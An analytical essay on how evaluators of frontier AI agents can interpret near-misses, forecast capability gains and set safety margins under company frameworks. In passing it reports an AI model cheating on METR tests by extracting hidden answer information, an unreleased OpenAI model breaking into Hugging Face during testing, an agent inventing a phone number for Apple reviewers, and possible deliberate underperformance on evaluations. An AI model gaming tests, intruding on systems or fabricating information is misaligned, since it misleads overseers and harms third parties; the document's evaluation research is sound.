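Counting completed steps measures how much an agent has done, but a forecaster wants to know how much is missing. One way to find out is to supply what seems to be missing and see whether the agent then finishes the task.

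Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of their tests measured whether an agent could acquire resources and set up copies of itself. The Gemini 1.0 models they tested usually failed, so they could not use the pass rate to distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that was far from succeeding. They therefore had a human expert help the agent and measured the help in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so an expert who chooses one of eight proposed actions supplies at most three bits.

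Measuring how much expert help an agent needs would separate agents that receive the same partial credit. Suppose the evaluator returns to the point in the second river run where the agent opened the file with the frozen sensor, and asks the agent for four possible next actions. If one of them is to check why a reading never changes, the expert only has to pick it, which gives the agent two bits of information. If the agent never proposes such a check in hundreds of attempts, the expert has to write the instruction. An agent that proposes the check could succeed by chance on another attempt, but one that never does probably couldn't.

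Phuong and colleagues also used expert help to estimate how often an agent would succeed alone. At every step, an expert chose the best of N proposals, and they assumed the agent had a one-in-N chance of making that choice unaided. With four proposals at each of ten steps, the estimated chance of success is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. In a second method, they divided the task into milestones, measured the agent's success rate from each milestone to the next, and multiplied the rates.

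Axel Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), on tasks where they could measure the true success rate. The milestone method underestimated success on many tasks, which they attributed to its restrictive assumptions. The expert method underestimated it on every task, and by more. This can happen when several proposals at a step would have worked. If any of the four proposals would have worked at eight of the ten steps, only two choices mattered, and the agent's chance of succeeding alone is closer to one in 16 than to one in a million. Someone forecasting with this method would mistake a near-miss for a distant failure.

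The amount of help is still useful for comparing models, provided the expert helps only when the agent is stuck and follows the same rules each time. If successive models need 20, 12 and 5 bits on the same task, that is better evidence of approaching success than a rising step count, because it measures the parts that agents could not do. But expert time is expensive, and experts may disagree about when an agent is stuck. The method also has no real track record as a forecast. Højmark and colleagues checked estimates only for existing agents, so their results don't show whether a small need for help predicts success in the next generation.

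### Can fine-tuning reveal a skill early?

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that still perform at the level of guessing can be used to predict when a larger model will begin to do better.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear earlier, in smaller models. A model that can only guess when shown a few examples may do clearly better than guessing after further training on the task, and with more training data, even smaller models improve. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded the size at which improvement began for each amount, and fitted a curve. They then extended the curve to the case of no fine-tuning to predict when ordinary models will acquire the skill.

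The main tests used four benchmarks on which larger models had already improved, so the predictions could be checked against known results. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. In some cases, the method accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than guessing.

This method comes closer than a step count to what the forecast claim needs, since it was designed for cases with no visible partial success. If a modest amount of fine-tuning had got an earlier model past the first obstacle on Cooling Tower, AISI would have learned something that the step count did not show. But four times the computation is often less than the increase from one model generation to the next, and doing better than guessing on a test is far from finishing a long attack. Agents also have to combine many skills,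 some of which they acquire in a later stage of training that the method does not model. Fine-tuning on hacking tasks requires access that outside evaluators often lack, and it produces a model with the hacking ability that people are worried about.

### How have forecasts of agents fared?

Most published forecasts of agent performance ignore individual failures and extrapolate from the trend in past scores. They are worth examining because a forecaster who uses near-misses should be able to beat them.

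Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six such methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested the methods on 38 older models, withholding the later results, and then used one of them to forecast agents' performance. This method uses the date to predict how highly people will rate the best new models in head-to-head comparisons of chatbot answers, then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score. It predicted that, at the beginning of 2026, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified would be 87 per cent for the best agents and 54 per cent for general-purpose agents with little elicitation.

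By then, Anthropic had reported 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5, and the benchmark's leaderboard listed it at 74.4 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. The forecast was therefore 6 points too high for the best agents and 20 points too low for agents with little elicitation.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a trend to 14 results on the benchmark from October 2024 to July 2026, which lets us express these errors in months. It found that the odds of solving a task (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that pace, the first forecast was about three months early and the second about six months late, which is respectable for forecasts made a year ahead. The larger error was in the gap between strong and weak elicitation, which Pimpale and colleagues expected to be 33 points. It was only 6 or 7, probably because developers had trained into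 the models much of what scaffolds used to supply.

METR forecasts the time horizon of AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 50 per cent time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled about every four months since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. Extending the slower trend by nine months gives 2 hours 24 minutes, and extending the faster one gives 4 hours 41 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes.

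METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, which includes both predictions, so the faster trend may not be as good a forecast as it looks. The uncertainty has since grown. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Evaluators can't score a forecast well if the outcome depends on how they treat cheating.

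AISI's trend for hacking, which tracks the 80 per cent time horizon with 2.5 million tokens per task, failed more clearly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

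A rough calculation shows how far the trend underestimated Mythos Preview. AISI estimated the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling that every 4.7 months gives about 40 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, but Mythos Preview completed all six of the test's longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those should take an expert at least eight hours. Because the test had no tasks longer than these, it could no longer measure the model's time horizon properly.

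AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend fit the past models well but predicted the next two poorly. AISI had good reason to call its curve an imperfect model and warn against treating it as a prediction. Thesis9 reports that it has since raised its forecasts repeatedly.

It is also hard to infer much about a particular near-miss from a trend in time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, because 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. A model that made the first jump quickly may therefore take longer to make the second. They object to treating equal multiples as equal progress, though they don't dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

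Extrapolating these trends has mostly underestimated progress, at least for hacking. That is a reason to expect models to succeed soon at tasks they now narrowly fail, but it is an equally strong reason to expect this for tasks they fail by a wide margin. Paying particular attention to near-misses requires evidence that they improve predictions based on the trend alone.

### Near-misses that last

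When a model partly succeeds at a task, the next model does not always complete it. On The Last Ones, AISI's chart includes eight models older than Mythos Preview, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and all of them made some progress without finishing. Someone who predicted after each model that the next would finish would have been wrong repeatedly before being right. Irregular's evasion exercises are a shorter example, since the comparison covers only two models.

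When near-misses persist through several generations of models, the test itself may be at fault. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and judged that at least 59 per cent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. If that is right, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty, and an agent working honestly should have scored no more than about 84 per cent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts the best scores at 96 to 97 per cent. Some of the last near-misses on this benchmark may therefore have disappeared because models had seen the official solutions in training, in which case they would only appear to support the claim that near-misses predict success.

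*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether agents can keep extending their own code over a series of steps. It counts a task as solved only if the agent gets full credit at every step. Each model attempts each of 69 tasks four times. Thirty-eight of the tasks remain unsolved, including 16 of the 20 in which the agent builds a system and then changes it release by release.

Two of its results show how much the definition of a near-miss can matter. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8 per cent of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1 per cent, but Gemini solved more tasks at least once, 19 against 17. On the tasks each model solved at least once, Claude succeeded in about three of its four attempts on average, and Gemini in about one and a half. If a task solved in some attempts but not others counts as a near-miss, Gemini probably has more of them, and a forecaster might expect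 its successor to gain more just by becoming consistent. If only unfinished runs with most steps complete count, Gemini might not have more.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To test whether near-misses predict success, an evaluator would have to define the prediction before testing the new model. Suppose the evaluator raises an alarm whenever a model averages at least half the steps on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 is the only model before Mythos Preview to trigger it. The alarm is false if it predicts that the next model from any company will finish, because GPT-5.4 came next and did not. It is correct if it predicts that the next Anthropic model on AISI's chart, or any model within three months, will finish. On Cooling Tower, the same rule raises no alarm before the later version of Mythos Preview succeeds. Because the result depends on how the prediction is defined, anyone who chooses the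 definition afterwards can get the answer they want.

To test the forecast claim, the evaluator also needs to count how many of the other failures the next model solves. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, and the evaluator labels 40 of them near-misses. The next model solves 30 of those 40, or 75 per cent. If it also solves 36 of the other 60, or 60 per cent, the label is only slightly useful for prediction, because the success rate on near-misses is just 15 percentage points higher. If it solves only 6 of the other 60, or 10 per cent, the label is very useful.

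The old model should also attempt all 100 tasks again, since a second try alone may turn some near-misses into successes. If it solves 10 of the 40 this time, a third of the next model's apparent hits could be due to luck. Both models need the same scaffold, token budget and grader. Otherwise the comparison would mix the forecast claim with the elicitation claim. The evaluator has to keep tasks that turn out to be embarrassing or dull, and remove faulty ones by a rule that does not depend on which model solved them.

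AISI's ranges can't supply such a count on their own. They have many steps and runs, but for this purpose they are only two or three tasks, and results on the steps within one attack are correlated. A benchmark like *Multi-step SWE* is better suited because it has dozens of separate tasks and records how many steps each agent passed. Researchers could rank its 38 unsolved tasks by those scores now, publish the ranking, and see whether the next models solve the tasks near the top first.

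## How should a safety threshold count near-misses?

A company about to release a model must use one set of test results, in which some failures look easy to fix, to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. It can't wait for a track record of near-misses. Safety frameworks generally expect evaluators to allow for capability that the tests didn't bring out, but let them judge how much to allow for.

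### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety buffer that the company later dropped. A model that passed the tests was supposed to stay below the dangerous level even with six times as much effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for more efficient methods. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had also run some tests without basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic disclosed both shortfalls in October 2024 and judged that they posed little risk.

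Anthropic replaced the buffer with two general requirements in the version it issued that month. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The policy's May 2025 edition allowed the company to release a model without extra safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

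The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December. It has no numerical margin and no rule for how hard evaluators must try. Instead, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence about capabilities and its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A test score now has less automatic effect, and any allowance for slips depends on the reasoning in the risk report.

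OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. OpenAI plans to combine frequent, inexpensive tests with occasional thorough ones. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, evaluators must either overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound for its true score.

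This framework is due to change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of it dates from December 2023, and that OpenAI decided in August that it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

Under the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. The alert should go off before a model could reach that level between rounds of tests. Evaluators also try to give the model suitable scaffolding, and may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

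The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rule on safety margins. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what realistic misusers could do, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They choose the size of the margin, but must consider possible under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. METR (2025) offers a template for this kind of safety framework, with sections on the resources evaluators need and on estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk.

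These provisions require evaluators to consider unused capability, but they don't settle whether a run that failed because of a stray unit counts as a success.

### The dispute over company scores

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly fail to support their claims of safety. He complained that the companies often didn't explain what result would have changed their minds. For example, OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had scored 70 per cent on them without using the internet, but OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

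Readers of the biology test reports also can't tell whether a model narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI judged its models only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages, but it did not define consistent help.

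Stein-Perlman also criticised weak elicitation, and his clearest example came from METR's RE-Bench. On a subset of its problems, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. That 0.30 difference for the same model is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. If the safety threshold were 0.40, both models would fall below it in Anthropic's tests, but Sonnet 3.6 would exceed it in METR's.

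Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He acknowledged there might be a good reason, but thought the company should explain it.

The number of attempts may account for part of the difference, because Anthropic allowed one attempt and METR's usual measure takes the best of several. It also accounted for part of the difference when Google DeepMind rescored Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap would still matter for safety, since a user could also try several times.

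Anthropic has since become more open about its uncertainty. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had said the same in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The risk reports should also give outsiders more of the reasoning that Stein-Perlman asked for.

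Anthropic has become less specific about which results would change its mind. It explains in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Leaving this open avoids tying safeguards to an outdated test, but it also makes it easier to decide what a near-miss means after seeing it.

### Four rules for one score

The invented agent from earlier succeeded in 12 per cent of its runs and slipped in another 60 per cent. Its score would be 72 per cent if every slip counted as a success, 30 per cent if every slip were fixed, and 21 per cent if half were fixed. If a company required stronger safeguards at 20 per cent, the measured score of 12 per cent would not trigger them.

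| Rule | Score | Does the model need stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Count slips as passes | 72% | Yes |
| Fix slips and rerun | 21% or 30% | Yes, but only narrowly at 21% |
| Add a safety margin | 12%, against a lower threshold | Yes, if the margin is at least 8 points |
| Use near-misses as a trigger for more testing | 12% for now | Undecided until the tests finish |

**Counting slips as passes** needs no further runs, but it exaggerates this agent's ability, since 30 per cent is the most that fixing slips would achieve. The rule is more useful for clearing a model than for restricting one. If the agent had slipped in only 5 per cent of runs, turning every slip into a success would raise its score to only 17 per cent, so an evaluator would know that fixing slips alone could not take it past the threshold. A larger budget or a better scaffold might still turn some of the other failures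 into successes.

**Fixing and rerunning** measures how many slipped runs would otherwise have succeeded, so the threshold doesn't have to rely on a guess. The agent is 8 percentage points short of the threshold and slipped in 60 per cent of runs. It will cross if the fix rescues at least 8 of every 60 slipped runs, or about 13 per cent. Some of the repairs described earlier had higher success rates than that. About three quarters of the runs rescued from unusable patches succeeded, and in the data-pipeline audit, correcting the benchmark's errors would have turned about 18 per cent of the affected tasks into passes. At the audit's rate, fixing every slip would take the agent over the threshold, to about 23 per cent, but fixing half of them would leave it short, at about 17 per cent.

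The rerun also needs to be large enough. With 100 independent runs, an agent whose true success rate is 21 per cent would score below 20 per cent more than a third of the time, while one with a true rate of 30 per cent would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. The original score is also less reassuring than it looks, because 12 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 20 per cent.

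A fix can also break runs that used to succeed. In the earlier example, this lowered the agent's score from 21 to 18 per cent, which is below the threshold. A business choosing between two versions of an agent should count that loss. But someone trying to misuse the model could run both versions and keep whichever worked, so a safety evaluator should be more cautious about subtracting the loss.

**A safety margin** lowers the threshold to allow for untested improvements. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the agent needs safeguards under an 8-point margin, which applies them from 12 per cent, but not under a 5-point margin, which applies them from 15 per cent. Five points would cover many of the differences between competent scaffolds in the controlled comparisons, but not the 36-point gain that Opus 4.5 made on CORE-Bench with a new scaffold. Any margin above 20 points would require safeguards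 for every model, including one that never succeeded at anything.

Anthropic's old buffer avoided this problem by measuring the margin in computation instead of points. But to apply it, an evaluator has to know how quickly scores rise with computation. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points, a sixfold increase adds about 8, and the agent reaches 19.8 per cent, just under the threshold. If each tenfold increase adds 25 points, a sixfold increase adds about 19, and the agent reaches 31 per cent. METR's template for developers of less advanced models includes a commitment to make this kind of estimate of how much training computation would take a model past the threshold. It also has developers set thresholds conservatively and try several scaffolds.

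A company can also define its margin relative to an earlier model. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Under such a rule, the company has to do the extra work however disputes over individual failures are resolved. The rule works better for reports than for expensive safeguards, which a company would not want to apply to every new model.

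**Using near-misses as a trigger** postpones the decision until the evaluator has better evidence. OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra, although the early evidence may not have been near-misses. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model placed at that level.

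OpenAI had acted before the final result was in. Constantin reports that it paused work on Astra and had been monitoring all of the model's tool use since 7 August. Interim protection is important because further testing involves running a possibly dangerous model with scaffolds designed to improve its performance.

A trigger also needs a number, a deadline and a default for when the deadline is missed. For example, a company could commit to rerunning the test whenever counting slips as passes would put a model over the threshold, and to applying the safeguards if the rerun isn't finished within three weeks. Without a deadline, a company could keep a model officially below the threshold for as long as it kept investigating.

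The rules work better together. For the invented agent, counting slips as passes gives 72 per cent, enough to justify a rerun. If the rerun gives 21 or 30 per cent, the agent needs the safeguards. If it gives only 14 per cent, the slips hid very little capability, and the company can compare 14 per cent with a slightly lowered threshold. The reduction can be modest because the evaluator has already tested the obvious fixes.

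### The cost of each mistake

Whether to require safeguards at 12 per cent also depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and F the cost of applying them to a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

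p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of danger is above 10 per cent. For a safeguard whose false alarms would do a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. A near-miss may therefore justify monitoring a model even if it doesn't justify halting its development.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of the risks of underestimating a model and the burden of taking precautions. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since introduced monitoring intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which requires about 20 per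 cent more computation. It also paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release.

A false alarm over Astra would have cost OpenAI roughly that much, plus the lost benefit of anything the model could have done in the meantime. The breach was more serious than a short delay but minor compared with the harms the frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When M is that large, a small probability is enough to justify an expensive safeguard.

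With a large enough M, this argument would require a company to restrict even a model that had failed in every way possible, because someone might yet find a trick that works. To avoid this, the estimate of p has to depend on how close the model came to succeeding. An agent that would reach the threshold if just 8 of its 60 slipped runs had succeeded is much more likely to be over it than one that never got past the first step, and the safeguards should reflect the difference. The value of p can also differ from the chance that the true score exceeds 20 per cent, because a benchmark is an imperfect measure of danger. A model could pass the threshold without being able to hurt anyone, or fall short of it and still help a skilled attacker.

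False alarms also do less obvious harm. Restrictions on a model that is good at finding software flaws also affect the people who want to fix them. If a company repeatedly announces that a model has crossed a threshold and nothing follows, its staff may ignore the warnings or argue for a higher threshold. These are reasons to prefer safeguards that a company can introduce quickly and lift once better tests have cleared the model.

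How easily the developer could correct a mistake also matters. If a later test gives a higher score, the developer can add monitoring to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to one whose weights (the numbers needed to run it) it has already published. People who download the weights can also keep improving the scaffold for years. The same 12 per cent should therefore worry a developer more if it plans to publish the weights.

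### Can any failure be excused as a slip?

Critics can object that these allowances have no natural limit, because after any failure someone can point to a change that would have prevented it. The agent that missed the frozen river sensor only needed a hint to look for one. By the same reasoning, an agent that solved nothing only needed to be given the solution. If every such failure counts as a slip, no test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

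The objection is strong when evaluators count slips as passes, because the result then depends entirely on untested labels. In the audit of agents that use websites and desktop software, two language models' labels for why runs had failed agreed only moderately. METR's researcher thought small fixes had resolved only about half of the failures METR had labelled spurious. An evaluator who wanted a high score could get one just by labelling failures generously.

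It is weaker when evaluators must fix and rerun. Evaluators who call a failure a slip are predicting that one general change will raise the score on tasks that the person making the change has not seen. If the score doesn't rise, the failures still count as failures. A hint about frozen sensors would fail this test on any set of tasks without a frozen sensor, and the agent that needed the solution would fail it on every set.

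An evaluator could still keep trying changes until one appeared to work. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 15 per cent and the evaluator tries ten changes that have no effect, with 100 runs for each. The best of the ten will score about 20 per cent on average, enough to reach the threshold by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by retesting the most successful change on new runs, ideally on new tasks.

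Evaluators' effort also needs a limit, and Anthropic's 2024 requirement to match what potential adversaries would do is a sensible one. If the realistic threat is an individual with a few days and a few thousand dollars, evaluators should spend at least that much before they accept a failure. They needn't allow for a change that only a large laboratory could make, unless a state that runs one might steal the model's weights. People will disagree about attackers' resources, but that question is at least about facts outside the transcript.

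A company that wants to release a model has a reason to describe the model's failures on dangerous tasks as real limitations. It may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. GPT-5.4's failures on CORE-Bench looked like a lack of understanding until a different scaffold removed nearly all of them. Evaluators should therefore have to show what they tried before they classify a large group of failures as real limitations, just as they have to rerun the agent before they count its slips as successes.

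### Having a second team try to beat the score

The second team that METR's guidelines recommend tries to raise the score using the same model and tasks, with a fixed amount of time and money. If it raises the invented agent's score from 12 to 25 per cent in a week, the first team's result was not a safe basis for a decision. If it fails, the more skilled the team was and the harder it tried, the more reassuring its failure is.

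The RE-Bench discrepancy and the CORE-Bench result were both unplanned versions of this check. On CORE-Bench, an outside researcher scored far higher than the team that ran the leaderboard. In both cases, the higher score came from people who did not depend on the lower one. A second team inside the same company might share the first team's scaffold and its assumptions about what the model can't do.

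Companies have begun to allow outside assessments, but mostly for purposes other than checking capability scores. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessments could reveal whether the safeguards work. However, they are not designed to detect a capability score that is too low, and that score determines whether the company applies the safeguards.

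Anthropic's external reviewers have a similar limitation. Under the current policy, they assess whether a risk report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree with it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and does not require them to run the model. The review is compulsory only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model capable of automating AI research, or when the trust that helps to oversee the company requests one. A reviewer could notice that a report counted 60 per cent of runs as failures because of slips, but somebody would still have to repeat those runs to learn what they would have achieved without the slips.

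### Looking for the best case

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose testing an agent on one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting, rather than on hundreds of short ones. Evaluators help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are studying, and they read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score. They want to find the most the agent can achieve under favourable conditions, because agents may soon commonly achieve the same without help.

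In the researchers' first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This involved signing the software, writing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because people might soon use agents to submit spam apps in large numbers.

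A pass/fail benchmark with no human help might have scored this run as zero. The method suits near-misses because the evaluator can fix a mistake during the run and see what the agent does next. On AISI's Cooling Tower range, an early obstacle kept the first version of Mythos Preview from reaching the later steps. Help at that point might have shown how many of those steps the model could complete.

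But the evaluator also has to judge which obstacles are incidental. The app-building agent needed help because it had forgotten where it had stored some credentials. METR's guidelines list difficulty using information from earlier in a run as a real limitation, so an evaluator who followed them strictly might have left the agent to fail. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that interventions make it harder to separate what the agent did from what people did for it, and recommend documenting every one. During the app-building run, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a grader that checked only whether the app was published would have missed.

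An open-world result can't be compared directly with a 20 per cent threshold. One success shows that a task is possible but gives little indication of how often the agent would succeed, and with so few runs, chance can outweigh the differences between models. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts, wherever this is affordable, but often it isn't. Another experiment of this type, in which Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, cost about $20,000. Open-world tests are better suited to thresholds based on whether a model can do something at all, such as complete an attack without human help. They are also a good choice when a cluster of near-misses has triggered extra testing.

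### Comparing projections with later results

To find out how much better people will get at using a model over the following year, evaluators have to record a projection and check it later. A second team or an open-world test can't show this. METR's guidelines also suggest this check, as a way to see whether evaluators' safety margins were large enough.

For the invented agent, the evaluator might record a measured score of 12 per cent and project that feasible improvements would raise it to no more than 30. Six months later, a team would run the same model on the same tasks with the best scaffold then available. A score of 28 per cent would be within the projection, while 45 per cent would mean that the evaluator had underestimated what was feasible and should allow for more next time. The team has to use the old model because a new one's score would reflect better training as well as better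 elicitation. It also has to check that the answers haven't become public, since a scaffold with web access could look them up.

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to cover changes in the company's safeguards since the last report, some of its decisions to use models internally, and goals it failed to meet. The policy does not list a comparison of past capability estimates with later measurements among these requirements, although one would fit easily into a report that comes out at least every six months.

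Companies would already have benefited from scoring their own projections. In 2024, Anthropic said the missing buffer posed little risk, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. By 2026, new models were far exceeding AISI's published trend for hacking tasks, and OpenAI said it had failed to monitor a model because it had underestimated the model. Past scores would have given a company a better idea of how large its errors usually were and whether they were growing.

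Such records would also give companies better evidence for choosing a margin. Suppose a company repeats its tests on 20 older models and finds that later scaffolds raised 18 of the scores by 8 points or less. An 8-point margin would have been enough for those 18 models, and the company could examine the other two for warning signs, such as an unusually high rate of slips. Twenty models are a small sample, and the next one may be different. Still, the results would give the companies that signed the EU's code a record of past accuracy to use when they set their margins.
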